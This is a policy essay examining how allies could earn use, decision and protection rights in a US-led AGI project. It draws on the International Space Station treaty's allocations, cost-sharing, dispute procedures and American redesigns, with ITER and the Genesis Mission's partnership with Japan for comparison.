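# Contribution-Based Rights in a US-Led AGI Project, with the International Space Station and ITER as Models

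## What contribution-based rights are and why they are proposed for AGI

Contribution-based rights are claims that a member of a joint project earns by supplying money, equipment, staff or a site. They can give the member a defined share of what the project produces, a part in running it, or some of each. On the International Space Station, the main American-led example, Japan, Canada and Europe supplied hardware and received fixed shares of the station's use. A similar bargain might suit a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The question is whether an ally's contribution could secure a share that the United States could not simply take back.

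A private bargain can have most of the same parts. Suppose a woman wants to build a cabin on her plot by a lake. Her neighbour, an electrician who has no land, offers to do the wiring and bring a generator, and they agree that he will have the cabin for four weeks every summer. His wiring and generator are a contribution in kind, which means goods or work instead of money. The four weeks are a use right. If she also agrees not to sell the cabin without his consent, he has a decision right too. She is still in charge, since she owns the land, deals with the builders, and has the final say when they disagree about things like the colour of the door.

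None of this settles what happens if she changes the locks. He can sue, if a court would enforce the agreement. He can take back the generator, but not the wiring, which is inside the walls. He can also refuse to make repairs that nobody else nearby knows how to make. These remedies are his recourse, and their strength depends little on how generous the promise was. He may be better off with a promise of four weeks and a generator he can take back than with a promise of eight weeks and no recourse.

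### Use, a say and protection

An ally that joins an AGI project may want to use the system, to have a say in how the project is run, or to be protected if the leader changes its mind. A government that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices wants use of the system. One that fears what the system might do, or whom its owner might arm with it, needs a say in the project, and extra computing time would not address that fear. Protection matters most to a government that has given up its own programme to join, because it would have nothing to fall back on.

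A party can have one of these rights without the others. A paying customer of an AI company can use its AI but has no say in the company's decisions, and has only the protection the contract gives. A country with a seat on an advisory council has a weak say and perhaps no use at all. The word "partnership" covers all of these arrangements, which is a good reason to ask which rights a given partnership includes. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, a veto over any change to the shares is a decision right, but its main effect is to protect use.

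### The station and ITER

The International Space Station is a permanently inhabited laboratory in low Earth orbit. In January 1984 the American president directed NASA, the US space agency, to develop a station and invited friendly countries to take part. The treaty now in force, the Intergovernmental Agreement of 1998, appears as a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Its five partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, and a group of European governments that count as one partner. They work under "the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". Under the treaty, a partner that supplies hardware for the orbiting station earns both a right to use it and a part in running it. NASA and each of the other partners set the percentages in separate memoranda of understanding.

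ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, intended to show that a fusion reaction can release much more heat than the machine puts into it. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and they contribute largely in kind, by manufacturing components. Their shares are unequal, but all of them have access to the results. An international organisation with its own director-general runs the project, under a council on which every member sits. The European Union, as host, pays the largest share of the cost. The United States does not lead ITER, so the project serves here as a contrast. It shows what members can obtain when no single government is in charge, but it is poor evidence of how the United States treats partners in a project it leads.

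### Why anyone proposes this for AGI

What an ally could own in an AGI project depends partly on two ingredients of AI, compute and model weights. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run a model. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the finished model needs chips whenever it runs. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Unlike a space station's laboratory module, which exists only once, the weights could be copied at almost no cost, even though they would be the most valuable thing the project makes.

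Most of the arguments for including allies have come from researchers outside government. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers from the research organisation Forethought, examines the idea that governments should develop AGI together. Its main proposal, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would leave day-to-day control with the United States and give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought argues that this looks unusually feasible for an international AGI project and would still carry much less risk of catastrophe than an American project alone.

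Allies have another motive for seeking these rights. Forethought argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. Countries inside the project would then want their rights settled early, and countries outside would want credible assurances about their sovereignty. That much acceleration is very uncertain, but a milder version of the argument assumes less. Most allies have little prospect of building a leading AI system alone, so their realistic alternative to a share in the project is to be a customer, on terms the seller can revise. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress on a line of research it does not currently plan to continue, so the idea is still some way from being a worked-out policy.

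### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

No US-led AGI project exists. American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. They hold the weights and decide, within the law, who may use the models.

The US government's recent dealings with these companies have left that arrangement in place. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six leading American firms agreed to a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and that the government is relying on industry self-regulation to respond to a run of AI safety failures. The standards are voluntary. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised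 to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Allied governments have no part in the accord.

A federal "Super Intelligence" programme need not have anything to do with AGI, because the term is now the US government's name for AI. On the same day, Trump signed an order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A few days later, he unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes the Force as a body that coordinates federal policy and talks to companies and the public, and reports that the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI for the time being.

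Private ownership of frontier models creates a difficulty for allies that the space station's partners did not have. The US government, which promised shares in the station, also owned its American modules. To promise Japan a tenth of the computing time on the best American model, a president would first need either a contract with the company that runs it or legal power over that company, both of which are possible.

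### The Genesis Mission and its first ally

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy runs. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but the mission has the narrower task of speeding up scientific research with AI. The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into one platform, use it to train models for particular sciences, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work.

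The Genesis Mission was a $5 billion effort as of July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies involved, and all four are listed in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of a Genesis consortium. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported contributions of $2.4 billion. Compute credits are contributions in kind, so part of the mechanism already operates within the United States, with companies contributing as states did to the space station.

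The order's only sentence on foreign governments directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, "to the extent appropriate". Another clause states that the order does not create any right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the United States. Executive orders routinely carry this disclaimer. Washington can still grant rights to an ally, but it must do so in a separate agreement.

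Japan has come closest. It became the mission's first international partner in June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The two governments each plan to contribute $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve of the department's national laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and quantum information, with access to the department's high-performance computers and Japan's supercomputer Fugaku.

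Much of that money is a contribution in kind. Darío Gil, the official who leads the mission, said the sums reflect the computing, data, facilities and expertise that each side brings, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). The closest thing to a use right that the article describes is a signed statement of intent, which lets each country's researchers have the same permissions and approvals as domestic ones. This equal treatment is valuable, but it is not a fixed share. American scientists have no guaranteed hours on federal supercomputers, so Japanese scientists on equal terms have none either. Neither the department's announcement nor FedScoop's account mentions an allotment of computing time, a Japanese vote on the mission's direction, or a procedure for disputes. The two sides were still discussing how to handle and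 share important data when they announced the deal.

Gil expected to name more partner countries later in 2026. South Korea has looser links. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *U.S. and Korea solidify AI-energy pact*, reports workshops in March between a Korean government-funded energy institute and two American national laboratories, but this is cooperation between research bodies, not national membership. Most allies encounter American AI policy as potential buyers. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes exporting the whole American technology stack, "from chips to models to standards", to allies and partners. A buyer gets the use of American AI and any protections in its contract.

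### Three tests for a share

Whether a promised share in an AGI project is worth a large contribution depends on three questions about the thing promised.

Only some benefits of an AGI project can be divided into shares. Computing time is one of them, since a partner can receive a tenth of the hours on a machine and no one else can use those hours. Knowledge is easier to offer equally because every member can have all of it at once. If the project avoids a catastrophe, everyone gains, including countries that contributed nothing, so that benefit cannot be divided among partners as a reward.

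It is harder for a partner to check that it has received what it was due when it uses a model over a network than when it buys laboratory time on the space station. An agency with time on the station knows whether its experiment ran. A government using a model remotely can count its hours, but it may struggle to tell whether it is getting the model the lead state uses at home or a less capable version.

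The value of a partner's share depends partly on whether the lead state can withdraw it after the partner has paid. The operator of a data centre in Texas can end an ally's access with a single command, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights held in the ally's own data centre, although that copy loses value as newer models overtake it. Shares that are hard to withdraw are also hard to obtain, because the lead state can foresee that it would struggle to take them back.

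Japan's place in the Genesis Mission is only moderately well protected. The announced terms don't divide computing time between the two countries, although they could. A Japanese researcher who was refused time would know it, but could not easily find out whether an American applicant would have been refused too. The whole plan also depends on future appropriations, so the American half could lapse in an ordinary budget dispute without anyone breaking a promise. Japan could respond by closing its Fugaku supercomputer to the American teams, but this would give it limited leverage because the Department of Energy's laboratories have faster machines.

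## How the space station treaty divided use and control, 1984 to 1998

Japan may use 12.8% of the space station power and crew time that it shares with the United States, Europe and Canada. Its place in the Genesis Mission has no such number. NASA and Japan agreed on the formula behind the 12.8% figure in March 1989, five years after the American invitation, and the figure stayed the same through a complete renegotiation in the 1990s.

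### From invitation to treaty

Canada, Japan and Europe accepted President Ronald Reagan's January 1984 invitation in principle between April and June 1985. They wanted better terms than the United States had offered them in the 1970s. According to Logsdon's *Together in Orbit* (1998), the Americans had settled the Space Shuttle's basic design and then told their partners, more or less on a "take it or leave it" basis, what they could contribute. Europe built Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the Shuttle's cargo bay, and Canada built the Shuttle's robotic arm. Both gained enough confidence from the experience to ask for a more equal deal. Japan had built nothing, because by the time it agreed on a reply, the American plans had changed so much that it had nothing left to join.

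NASA was cautious too. In *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, Cline, Finarelli and colleagues (2002), who worked in the programme on the American, Canadian and European sides, recall that NASA planned a station that would work by itself and asked the partners for additions that would make it better. It wanted no foreign hardware on the critical path, meaning the parts needed to finish the station. This protected the Americans from other countries' delays but left the partners with little to withhold. NASA later made an exception for the Canadian arm that helps assemble the station. Russia's contributions joined the critical path in the 1990s, which, according to Cline and colleagues, gave it a good deal of bargaining power.

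Formal negotiations began in 1986. The United States wanted a separate agreement with each partner government, so its delegation had to travel from capital to capital, asking each government to accept the changes the others had won. The partners found this impractical. The Americans agreed to a single treaty at the end of 1987, according to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014). The governments signed the treaty on 29 September 1988.

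That treaty lasted less than ten years. President Bill Clinton ordered a redesign of the station in early 1993, and in December the partners invited Russia to join. Farand, in *The Space Station Cooperative Framework*, attributes a major restructuring of the agreements to these two events. The negotiators had hoped to make only small changes, but once Russia asked for revisions, the other partners did too, and the second negotiation took about as long as the first. The partners signed the present treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement, on 29 January 1998.

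Ratification was slow. The 1988 treaty took effect only for the United States and Japan, and its successor did not take effect for Europe until early 2007. NASA's memorandum with the European Space Agency (ESA) followed in January 2008, days before the launch of Columbus, Europe's laboratory. Until then, as Ferrazzani and Farand point out, Europe worked almost entirely under a one-page arrangement in which governments promised to follow the treaty as far as their own laws allowed. Relying on provisional promises for nine years did little harm because the station project was itself slow, but an AGI project might reach its goal before the allied parliaments had voted to ratify its treaty.

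### Treaty, memoranda and implementing arrangements

The station's rules come in three layers. The first is the treaty, which binds governments. The second is a set of four memoranda of understanding, which contain the percentages and procedures. NASA has one with each of the other partners' agencies (for Japan, with the government itself). The third is a set of implementing arrangements, in which the agencies settle particular tasks and trades. Each layer must conform to the one above.

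Earlier joint space projects had relied only on memoranda between agencies. Ferrazzani and Farand give three reasons why the station also needed a treaty: it would cost each partner billions over many years, it had no fixed end date, and it raised matters that no space agency can settle, such as whose law applies on board. In American law the treaty is an executive agreement, which did not need formal ratification by the Senate. Ferrazzani and Farand reject the view that this weakened the American commitment. They argue that it meant American negotiators had to keep every promise within the US law of the time. An American president could probably make an AGI agreement in the same way, and its promises would also have to fit within existing US law.

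The percentages are in the memoranda, so the memoranda's legal standing matters. Some partner governments treat a deal between agencies as only a political commitment. The negotiators spent a lot of time on this point and generally accepted that the memoranda would count as international agreements in their own right.

NASA is a party to every memorandum. Europe and Japan have no memorandum with each other, and their obligations to each other pass through NASA. The negotiators pictured the arrangement as a wheel, with the United States as the hub, the memoranda as the spokes and the treaty as the rim. Cline and colleagues explain that the separate memoranda gave NASA more control over the details and let a partner raise awkward matters with NASA in private. In the treaty negotiations, where all the partners met together, they could form coalitions.

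The treaty guards against NASA rewriting its deal with one partner at another's expense. Under Article 4, in the text published by the Government of Canada, a memorandum's signatories cannot amend a provision that sets out another agency's rights without that agency's written consent. For example, NASA's memorandum with Europe includes Japan's 12.8% share, and NASA and Europe cannot change it there unless Japan agrees.

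### Who may use what

Article 9 of the treaty bases use rights on two kinds of hardware. User elements are the places where experiments run, mainly the laboratories. Infrastructure elements keep the station working and supply it with services such as electrical power and robotic servicing. A partner that builds a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners whose infrastructure makes the laboratory usable. Both sides benefit from this exchange, because Europe's Columbus laboratory would be useless without American electricity, and NASA gains laboratory space.

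NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed on the same day as the treaty, gives the figures. Europe keeps 51% of the experiment space in its laboratory, Columbus, and Japan keeps 51% of the space in its own, Kibo. NASA gets 46.7% of each, and Canada, which built no laboratory, gets 2.3%. NASA keeps 97.7% of the American laboratories, and Canada gets the other 2.3%. The partners give NASA space in the European and Japanese laboratories partly in return for its work managing the whole programme.

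Experiments also need power and astronauts' time. The partners first set aside what the station needs to keep running. NASA gets 76.6% of the rest, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. At the start, only power and crew time were rationed, and partners could use other resources, such as data handling, without an allotment. Each share belongs to the partner rather than to its laboratory, so Europe could spend some of its crew time on an experiment in an American module.

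Europe controls half of a laboratory but only a twelfth of the shared crew time. If its experiments need a lot of astronaut time, Europe will run out of crew hours before it runs out of laboratory space. An ally that negotiated for a large share of an AI system's features but a small share of the compute would be in a similar position.

Russia stands outside this division and keeps all of its own laboratories and nearly all of the resources that its modules produce. Cline and colleagues call this "keep what you bring", and explain that the negotiators could not find an acceptable way to price Russian goods and services while the country was leaving central planning. The arrangement also avoided an argument among the older partners. The station's power and crew time are limited, and the 1988 agreements had no procedure for admitting a new partner, but Russia brought its own resources, so the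 others did not have to divide theirs again. For a planned crew of seven, Russia would have the time of three people and the other four partners would share the time of the remaining four.

### One hundred hours of crew time

Suppose the crew has 100 hours left for research after maintenance and Russia's separate portion. Article 9.3 of the memorandum makes each of the four partners responsible for a percentage of their common operating costs equal to its percentage of the shared resources. If those costs were $500 million in a year (an invented figure), the hours and costs would be divided as follows.

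| Partner | Share | Crew time | Common operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 76.6 hours | $383.0 million |
| Japan | 12.8% | 12.8 hours | $64.0 million |
| Europe | 8.3% | 8.3 hours | $41.5 million |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3 hours | $11.5 million |

The real pool is larger. ESA's *International Space Station legal framework* gives Europe's 8.3% share as about 13 hours a week, which implies roughly 157 hours a week for the four partners together.

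Common costs are those of running the station as a whole, such as the control centres, joint planning, and flights that carry crew and supplies. Each partner pays to run its own modules and prepare its own experiments. No partner can charge the others for developing hardware. The partners set a ceiling on common costs each year, though their operations board can raise it.

Europe starts using Columbus and paying towards the station's running costs once the laboratory has passed its checks in orbit. This protects a partner whose laboratory is stuck on the ground from paying to run a station it cannot yet use. Sharing the running costs was also meant to keep the partners committed. The Americans and Europeans had learned from Spacelab that a partner should have a stake in operating a facility as well as in building it.

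### Where the percentages came from

Extracts from the 1989 memorandum, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, show how the 12.8% was calculated. NASA took 20% of the shared resources for its equipment for mounting experiments outside the station, and Canada took 3%. The remaining 77% was split equally among the American, European and Japanese laboratories, at about 25.7% each. Japan and Europe each received half of their own laboratory's portion, or 12.8%. NASA received the other halves and all of its own laboratory's portion, which, with its initial 20%, gave it about 71.3%.

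By 1998 Europe's share had fallen to 8.3% and Canada's to 2.3%, while NASA's had risen to 76.6%. The 1998 memorandum gives no formula for these figures. Europe's share may have shrunk partly because Europe needed less after abandoning a free-flying laboratory, whose servicing would have come out of its share. The partners could bargain over the percentages whenever they reopened the agreements, but the percentages were fixed between negotiations.

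The 1989 formula counts each laboratory equally, whatever it cost, and none of these figures measures spending. At the 1988 signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*, Japan was to contribute a laboratory worth $2 billion and Canada a servicing system worth $1 billion. If shares had been proportional to spending, Canada would have received half as much as Japan. Instead, it received less than a quarter as much of the shared resources, and it had no laboratory in which it could keep 51% of the use.

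Fixed shares protected the other partners when NASA's costs grew far beyond its plans. Under a formula based on spending, each American overrun would have shrunk their portions. Under the fixed percentages, spending more or less than planned does not change a partner's share. Fixed shares would protect allies in an AGI project in the same way, since American spending on data centres could easily outgrow any ally's contribution within a year or two. However, the United States might not agree to fixed shares if it expected that to happen.

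### Paying in goods, and failing to pay

Governments dislike sending money abroad to pay for another country's programme, so the agreements encourage partners to cover their share of the common costs with goods or services instead. Europe can do so by assigning staff to joint operations, flying cargo to the station or relaying communications. NASA must agree to each offset, and the other partners have a right to be consulted. Europe still owes any costs it does not cover this way.

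ESA and NASA arranged the launch of Europe's Columbus laboratory by barter. ESA needed a Shuttle flight to put Columbus into orbit, and NASA needed two more nodes, the modules that connect other modules. ESA paid European companies to build the nodes and gave them to NASA, along with some laboratory equipment, in return for the launch. This kept European taxpayers' money in European industry, and NASA got two modules without paying for them out of the station budget.

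Under the memorandum, Europe makes two separate trades. It provides the nodes and other goods in exchange for the Shuttle launch, and it gives up part of Columbus in exchange for American and Canadian infrastructure and NASA's management. ESA combines the two when it describes Europe's 51% of Columbus as part of an exchange for Shuttle transport.

When the partners barter, they only have to agree that the two sides of the trade seem equal. They do not have to match them dollar for dollar, which saves them from auditing each other's accounts. The drawback is that what seems equal may depend on who needs the deal more, so a country offering NASA a module that NASA can do without should expect less in return.

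Under Article 9.8, if a partner does not run its own hardware or meet its share of the common costs, the other partners meet with it to discuss what to do. The discussion can lead to "an appropriate reduction" of the partner's rights to its allocations. This penalty is not automatic, and the article has no formula for its size or voting rule for imposing it.

This formally applies to NASA too, but in practice the partners could more easily cut Canada's 2.3% share than NASA's, because NASA supplies most of the power and coordinates the whole station. Each partner's promises also depend on its legislature approving the money, a condition that became important when the United States redesigned the station.

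### When the partners disagree

Most operating decisions never reach senior officials. Each partner plans its use of the station five years ahead and chooses its own users. If its plan stays within its allocations and does not clash with another partner's, approval is automatic. Two panels, one for operations and one for use, deal with clashes by consensus. Whatever they cannot settle goes to the Multilateral Coordination Board. All five partners sit on the board, and NASA chairs it.

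Article 8.1.b of the memorandum sets the board's rule. Its decisions should come by consensus, but if the members cannot agree in the time available, the NASA chair decides. This keeps the station from seizing up when, say, two partners want the same astronaut on the same morning. There are three limits on the chair's power:

- The board cannot change rights that the memorandum specifically gives to a partner. It can reschedule a European experiment, for instance, but it cannot turn Europe's 8.3% into 6%.
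- A partner can refuse to apply a disputed decision to its own hardware while consultations continue.
- If a disagreement is not mainly about technical or programme matters, and especially if it is political, the chair cannot decide it at all. The partners can only consult.

Suppose NASA wants every laboratory to stop its experiments for two weeks while astronauts repair a cooling pump, and ESA thinks one week is enough. If the board cannot agree, the NASA chair can order two weeks. Europe may keep Columbus running in the second week while the agencies consult, but it cannot make NASA reopen the American laboratory. Columbus would still depend on the station's shared power and cooling, so the right to refuse might not help Europe much. If the pump failure became an emergency and there was no agreed procedure for it, NASA could decide alone once time for consultation ran out.

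The right to refuse and the exception for political issues were new in 1998. The earlier memorandum (NASA and ESA, 1988) let the chair decide any deadlocked issue within the board's remit and protected only the rights written into the text. The partners gained some power in the renegotiation. Russia's strong position may have helped, since the older partners proposed their own revisions during those talks.

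The memorandum makes an exception for political issues but does not appoint anyone to decide whether an issue is political. If NASA called a dispute technical and Japan called it political, that disagreement would itself go to consultation. Consultation starts with officials the agencies designate, then moves up to the heads of the agencies and then to governments. Arbitration requires the agreement of the governments concerned. In 1988 Canada and Europe exchanged letters confirming that they were willing to arbitrate, but they did not repeat this in 1998.

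Cline and colleagues report that in the early years NASA hardly ever had to decide alone. They see this as a success for consensus, and they were well placed to judge. However, the record would look much the same if the partners gave way because they knew NASA would decide if they deadlocked. A dispute from 2001 suggests that some real bargaining took place. Russia sold a spare seat on its Soyuz spacecraft to an American tourist, and the partners argued in public about whether and when he should fly. They eventually agreed on criteria for his visit, and published general rules for crew members in January 2002. But Russia had its own spacecraft and modules, which made it much harder to overrule than Canada.

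A partner can exercise the right to refuse only if it has its own hardware. An ally whose share of an AGI project consisted of remote access to a data centre in Texas would have nothing to apply that right to.

### Owning a module and selling its use

Under Article 6 of the treaty, each partner owns the modules it supplies. Under Article 5, it registers them as its own space objects and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. For patent law, an invention made in Japan's Kibo module is treated as made in Japan, even if the inventor is French. Ownership does not remove the other partners' use rights, because the treaty makes both ownership and jurisdiction subject to the rest of the agreements. For example, Europe's ownership of the Columbus module does not entitle it to close the module to NASA.

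Ownership gives a partner some control over military use, one of the most difficult subjects of the negotiations. The US Department of Defense insisted on being free to do national security work in the American modules without asking anyone. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted a station for exclusively peaceful purposes. The American negotiators knew that their government would not give way, even if that meant losing its partners. In the end, each partner got to decide what counts as peaceful in the modules it supplied, and the governments confirmed this in letters they exchanged when they signed the treaty. Europe could therefore refuse a Pentagon experiment in Columbus, the European module, even in the share allotted to the United States.

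Article 9 bars a partner from using this right to cut off resources that come from the station's infrastructure. Canada's main contribution, the robotic arm, counts as infrastructure, so Canada can refuse very little. Europe and Japan can keep military work out of their laboratories, but not out of the rest of the station. The compromise also depended on the station having separate modules with separate owners. Partners in an AGI project would probably disagree about military use too, but they could not divide a single set of model weights in the same way.

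Finally, a partner can sell or barter any part of its allocations and keep the proceeds. If Japan has more crew time than it needs one year, it can trade the surplus to Europe on whatever terms they agree. Selling to outsiders is harder. Before a country outside the partnership, or a company under its jurisdiction, can use a laboratory, the seller must notify all the partners and obtain their consensus, so any of the other four can block the sale. Outsiders therefore use part of a sponsoring partner's share, as Brazil did through NASA.

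## American redesigns of the station and what partners could do, 1984 to 2009

The agreements fixed Europe's share of crew time at 8.3%, but the total amount of crew time depended on the size of the crew, which was limited by living quarters and a lifeboat that NASA was supposed to build. In 2001 the United States put off both, and the planned crew fell from seven people to three. This probably hurt the partners more than any other American change to the station.

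### Space Station Freedom and the 1993 redesign

In 1984 NASA expected to build the station for $8 billion, not counting launch costs. By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion for the project, then called Space Station Freedom, and NASA had not launched any part of the station. Most of the money had gone to designing and redesigning it, according to *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress (Smith 2003).

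After a 1991 redesign shrank the station, the White House science office and a National Research Council board both concluded that materials research could not justify building it. They also questioned how much biology research it could support without a centrifuge, which would spin plants and animals to create artificial gravity so that scientists could compare them with weightless ones. NASA then agreed to launch a centrifuge.

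The largest redesign came in 1993. NASA told the incoming Clinton administration that costs had grown by another $1 billion, and the president gave it 90 days to produce a cheaper station that would operate for 10 years instead of 30. On 2 September, five days before the cheaper design came out, the White House announced a preliminary agreement with Russia to build a station together. The joint design replaced the cheaper one, with room for six people instead of four, a quarter more usable space and more electrical power. NASA expected to spend $17.4 billion building it. NASA said working with Russia would save $2 billion, but Congress's auditors calculated in 1994 that it would cost almost as much as it saved.

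The existing partners did fairly well out of this. Congress had nearly cancelled Freedom, so their realistic alternative was a smaller station or none. Europe and Canada also got a place in the talks that they had no guaranteed right to. Under the 1988 treaty, only governments for which it was in force could amend it, and those were the United States and Japan. As Ferrazzani and Farand point out, Europe and Canada took part anyway, through fifteen rounds of negotiation between April 1994 and December 1996.

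The partners changed their plans too. Canada's new government, faced with a large deficit, decided in February 1994 to leave the project, then agreed to stay with a revised contribution. Europe gave up a small spaceplane as well as its free-flying laboratory, but these cuts mainly reduced its own programme. Russia launched Zvezda, the module where the first crews would live, more than two years late. Nobody could live on the station until it arrived, and the delay added to NASA's costs.

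### The 2001 cuts

By 2000 the estimated cost of building the station had risen from $17.4 billion to at least $24.1 billion, and Congress had capped development spending at $25 billion. In January 2001, as George W. Bush took office, NASA disclosed that it needed another $4 billion, which grew to $4.8 billion by June. Congress's auditor, the GAO, said even that figure might be wrong because NASA had no good system for tracking its costs.

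The new administration kept to the cap by building less. In its February 2001 budget plan, it cancelled a propulsion module and deferred Node 3, one of the two nodes that ESA was supplying. It also indefinitely deferred the habitation module, where four of the crew would live, and the crew rescue vehicle, which would bring at least four people home in an emergency. The reduced station, which the administration called "core complete", would have only one lifeboat, a Russian Soyuz spacecraft with three seats.

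The 1998 agreements tie the partners' rights to the habitation module and the rescue vehicle. Article 3.2 of NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* lists both among the things NASA "will design, develop and provide on orbit". Under Article 8.3.c, the crew grows to seven once both are working, and NASA, Europe, Japan and Canada then share the time of four people. With a crew of three, NASA and Russia each start with half of the time left after maintenance. Article 11.1 divides the places on the crew in the same way.

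Even under the three-person arrangement, NASA and Russia would have to adjust their halves to make room for Europe once its Columbus laboratory was working. But every crew had to include at least one American and one Russian, so Europe, Japan and Canada could hope for at most one place, to be taken in turns. NASA and Russia had claims on that place as well.

Cutting the crew from seven to three reduced it by a little over half, but reduced research time by almost nine-tenths, assuming the four extra astronauts would have made no extra maintenance work. Running and maintaining the station took about two and a half people. A crew of three would therefore have half of one person's time left for research, while a crew of seven would have had four and a half people's time.

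Flight International put the result at 100 minutes of research a week for ESA and 30 for Canada. These figures roughly match the partners' shares of 20 hours, or half of a 40-hour week. Europe's 8.3% comes to 100 minutes and Canada's 2.3% to 28. Both partners still had the percentages they had negotiated. An ally with a tenth of an AGI project's computing time could likewise keep its percentage but get less computing time if the United States built fewer data centres than planned, unless the agreement also guaranteed a minimum number of hours on a stated number of chips.

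Europe, Japan and Canada had by then spent about $8.2 billion of the $11 billion they planned to put into the station, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Much of it had paid for equipment that was useful only on this station, so leaving would have wasted that money.

All three partners protested, calling the situation "unacceptable" and accusing NASA of breaking its word, Flight International reported. ESA's member states withheld 60% of their station funding until NASA made its position clear, and Japan planned to renegotiate its commitment. But Europe kept working. In November 2001, ESA's ministers confirmed that Europe would fulfil all its commitments and expected NASA to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The following year, Cline and colleagues, one of whom worked at NASA, described the American decision as "unilateral".

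### The wait for a crew of six, and the lost centrifuge

The cheapest remedy was to keep two Soyuz lifeboats at the station, which would allow a crew of six. The agreements complicated this because they set out shares only for crews of three and seven. The negotiators had foreseen a crew of six but found it so difficult to divide that they left it to future talks. NASA could ask Russia for extra Soyuz spacecraft, but the two would have to negotiate the price.

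An American law passed in 2000 then made it harder to pay that price. It barred NASA, with narrow exceptions, from paying Russia for station services unless the president certified that Russia was keeping missile and weapons technology from Iran. European scientists were waiting for research time partly because of a dispute about Iranian missiles, and the station agreements gave them no say in that dispute. Congress relaxed the ban in 2005.

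In December 2002 the heads of the partner agencies agreed to choose a final design for the station within a year, although the Bush administration was still committed only to the three-person version. Two months later the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew. NASA grounded the remaining Shuttles, the only vehicles that could carry most of the unfinished parts, and the partners cut the station's crew to two to save supplies. The assembly plan that followed the agency heads' January 2005 meeting finally included a permanent crew of six, starting in January 2009 (Smith 2006, *Space Stations*).

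Columbus was due to launch in October 2002 under the memorandum but reached the station in February 2008. Europe's share took effect once the laboratory had passed its checks. Japan's main Kibo laboratory arrived in June 2008, and the crew grew to six in May 2009, eight years after the cuts. The Columbia accident caused part of the delay. Ferrazzani and Farand estimate that it imposed extra costs and delays on every partner for almost three years.

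Japan was building the centrifuge and the module to house it in return for Shuttle flights to launch Kibo. A redesign in 1991 had led NASA to promise a centrifuge, and a NASA advisory task force stressed the need for it as recently as 2002. In January 2004, Bush directed NASA to retire the Shuttle in 2010 and to limit its station research to work that would help send people to the Moon and Mars. In September 2005, NASA decided that it did not need the centrifuge and dropped it.

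Japan lost a project that its engineers had worked on for years, but little research time. The centrifuge module counted as an American laboratory even though Japan was building it, so nearly all its experiment space would have gone to NASA. Japan also received the launches it had been working to earn when Shuttles carried up the parts of Kibo on three flights in 2008 and 2009.

### Appeals, funding, courts and withdrawal

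The partners could object to American design changes through a formal procedure. During construction, a control board chaired by NASA decided the station's configuration and assembly order. Under Article 7.1.d of the memorandum, ESA could appeal the chair's decision to a committee that NASA and ESA chaired together. While the appeal was pending, ESA did not have to apply the decision to its own hardware, but NASA could apply it to NASA hardware.

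If the board orders a new type of hatch for every laboratory, ESA can appeal and leave Columbus as it is until the committee decides. The procedure was much less useful in 2001, because the habitation module and the rescue vehicle were both American. ESA had no hardware of its own to exempt from the change, and an appeal would not have obliged NASA to keep building in the meantime. In any case, the White House had made the decision in a budget.

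That made the treaty's funding clause more important. Article 15, in the text published by the Government of Canada, makes each partner's financial obligations "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds". The United States could hardly have signed without this condition, because American law forbids the government to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. Each partner also promises its "best efforts" to obtain the money, which keeps the commitment from being empty.

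It is debatable how much the second part requires. The space lawyer Gantt (2002), in *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law*, reads it as a duty that begins with the president's annual budget request. If the president requests the money and Congress refuses, the United States is excused to the extent of the shortfall. Gantt thinks "best efforts" probably requires more than ordinary good faith, because it implies diligence.

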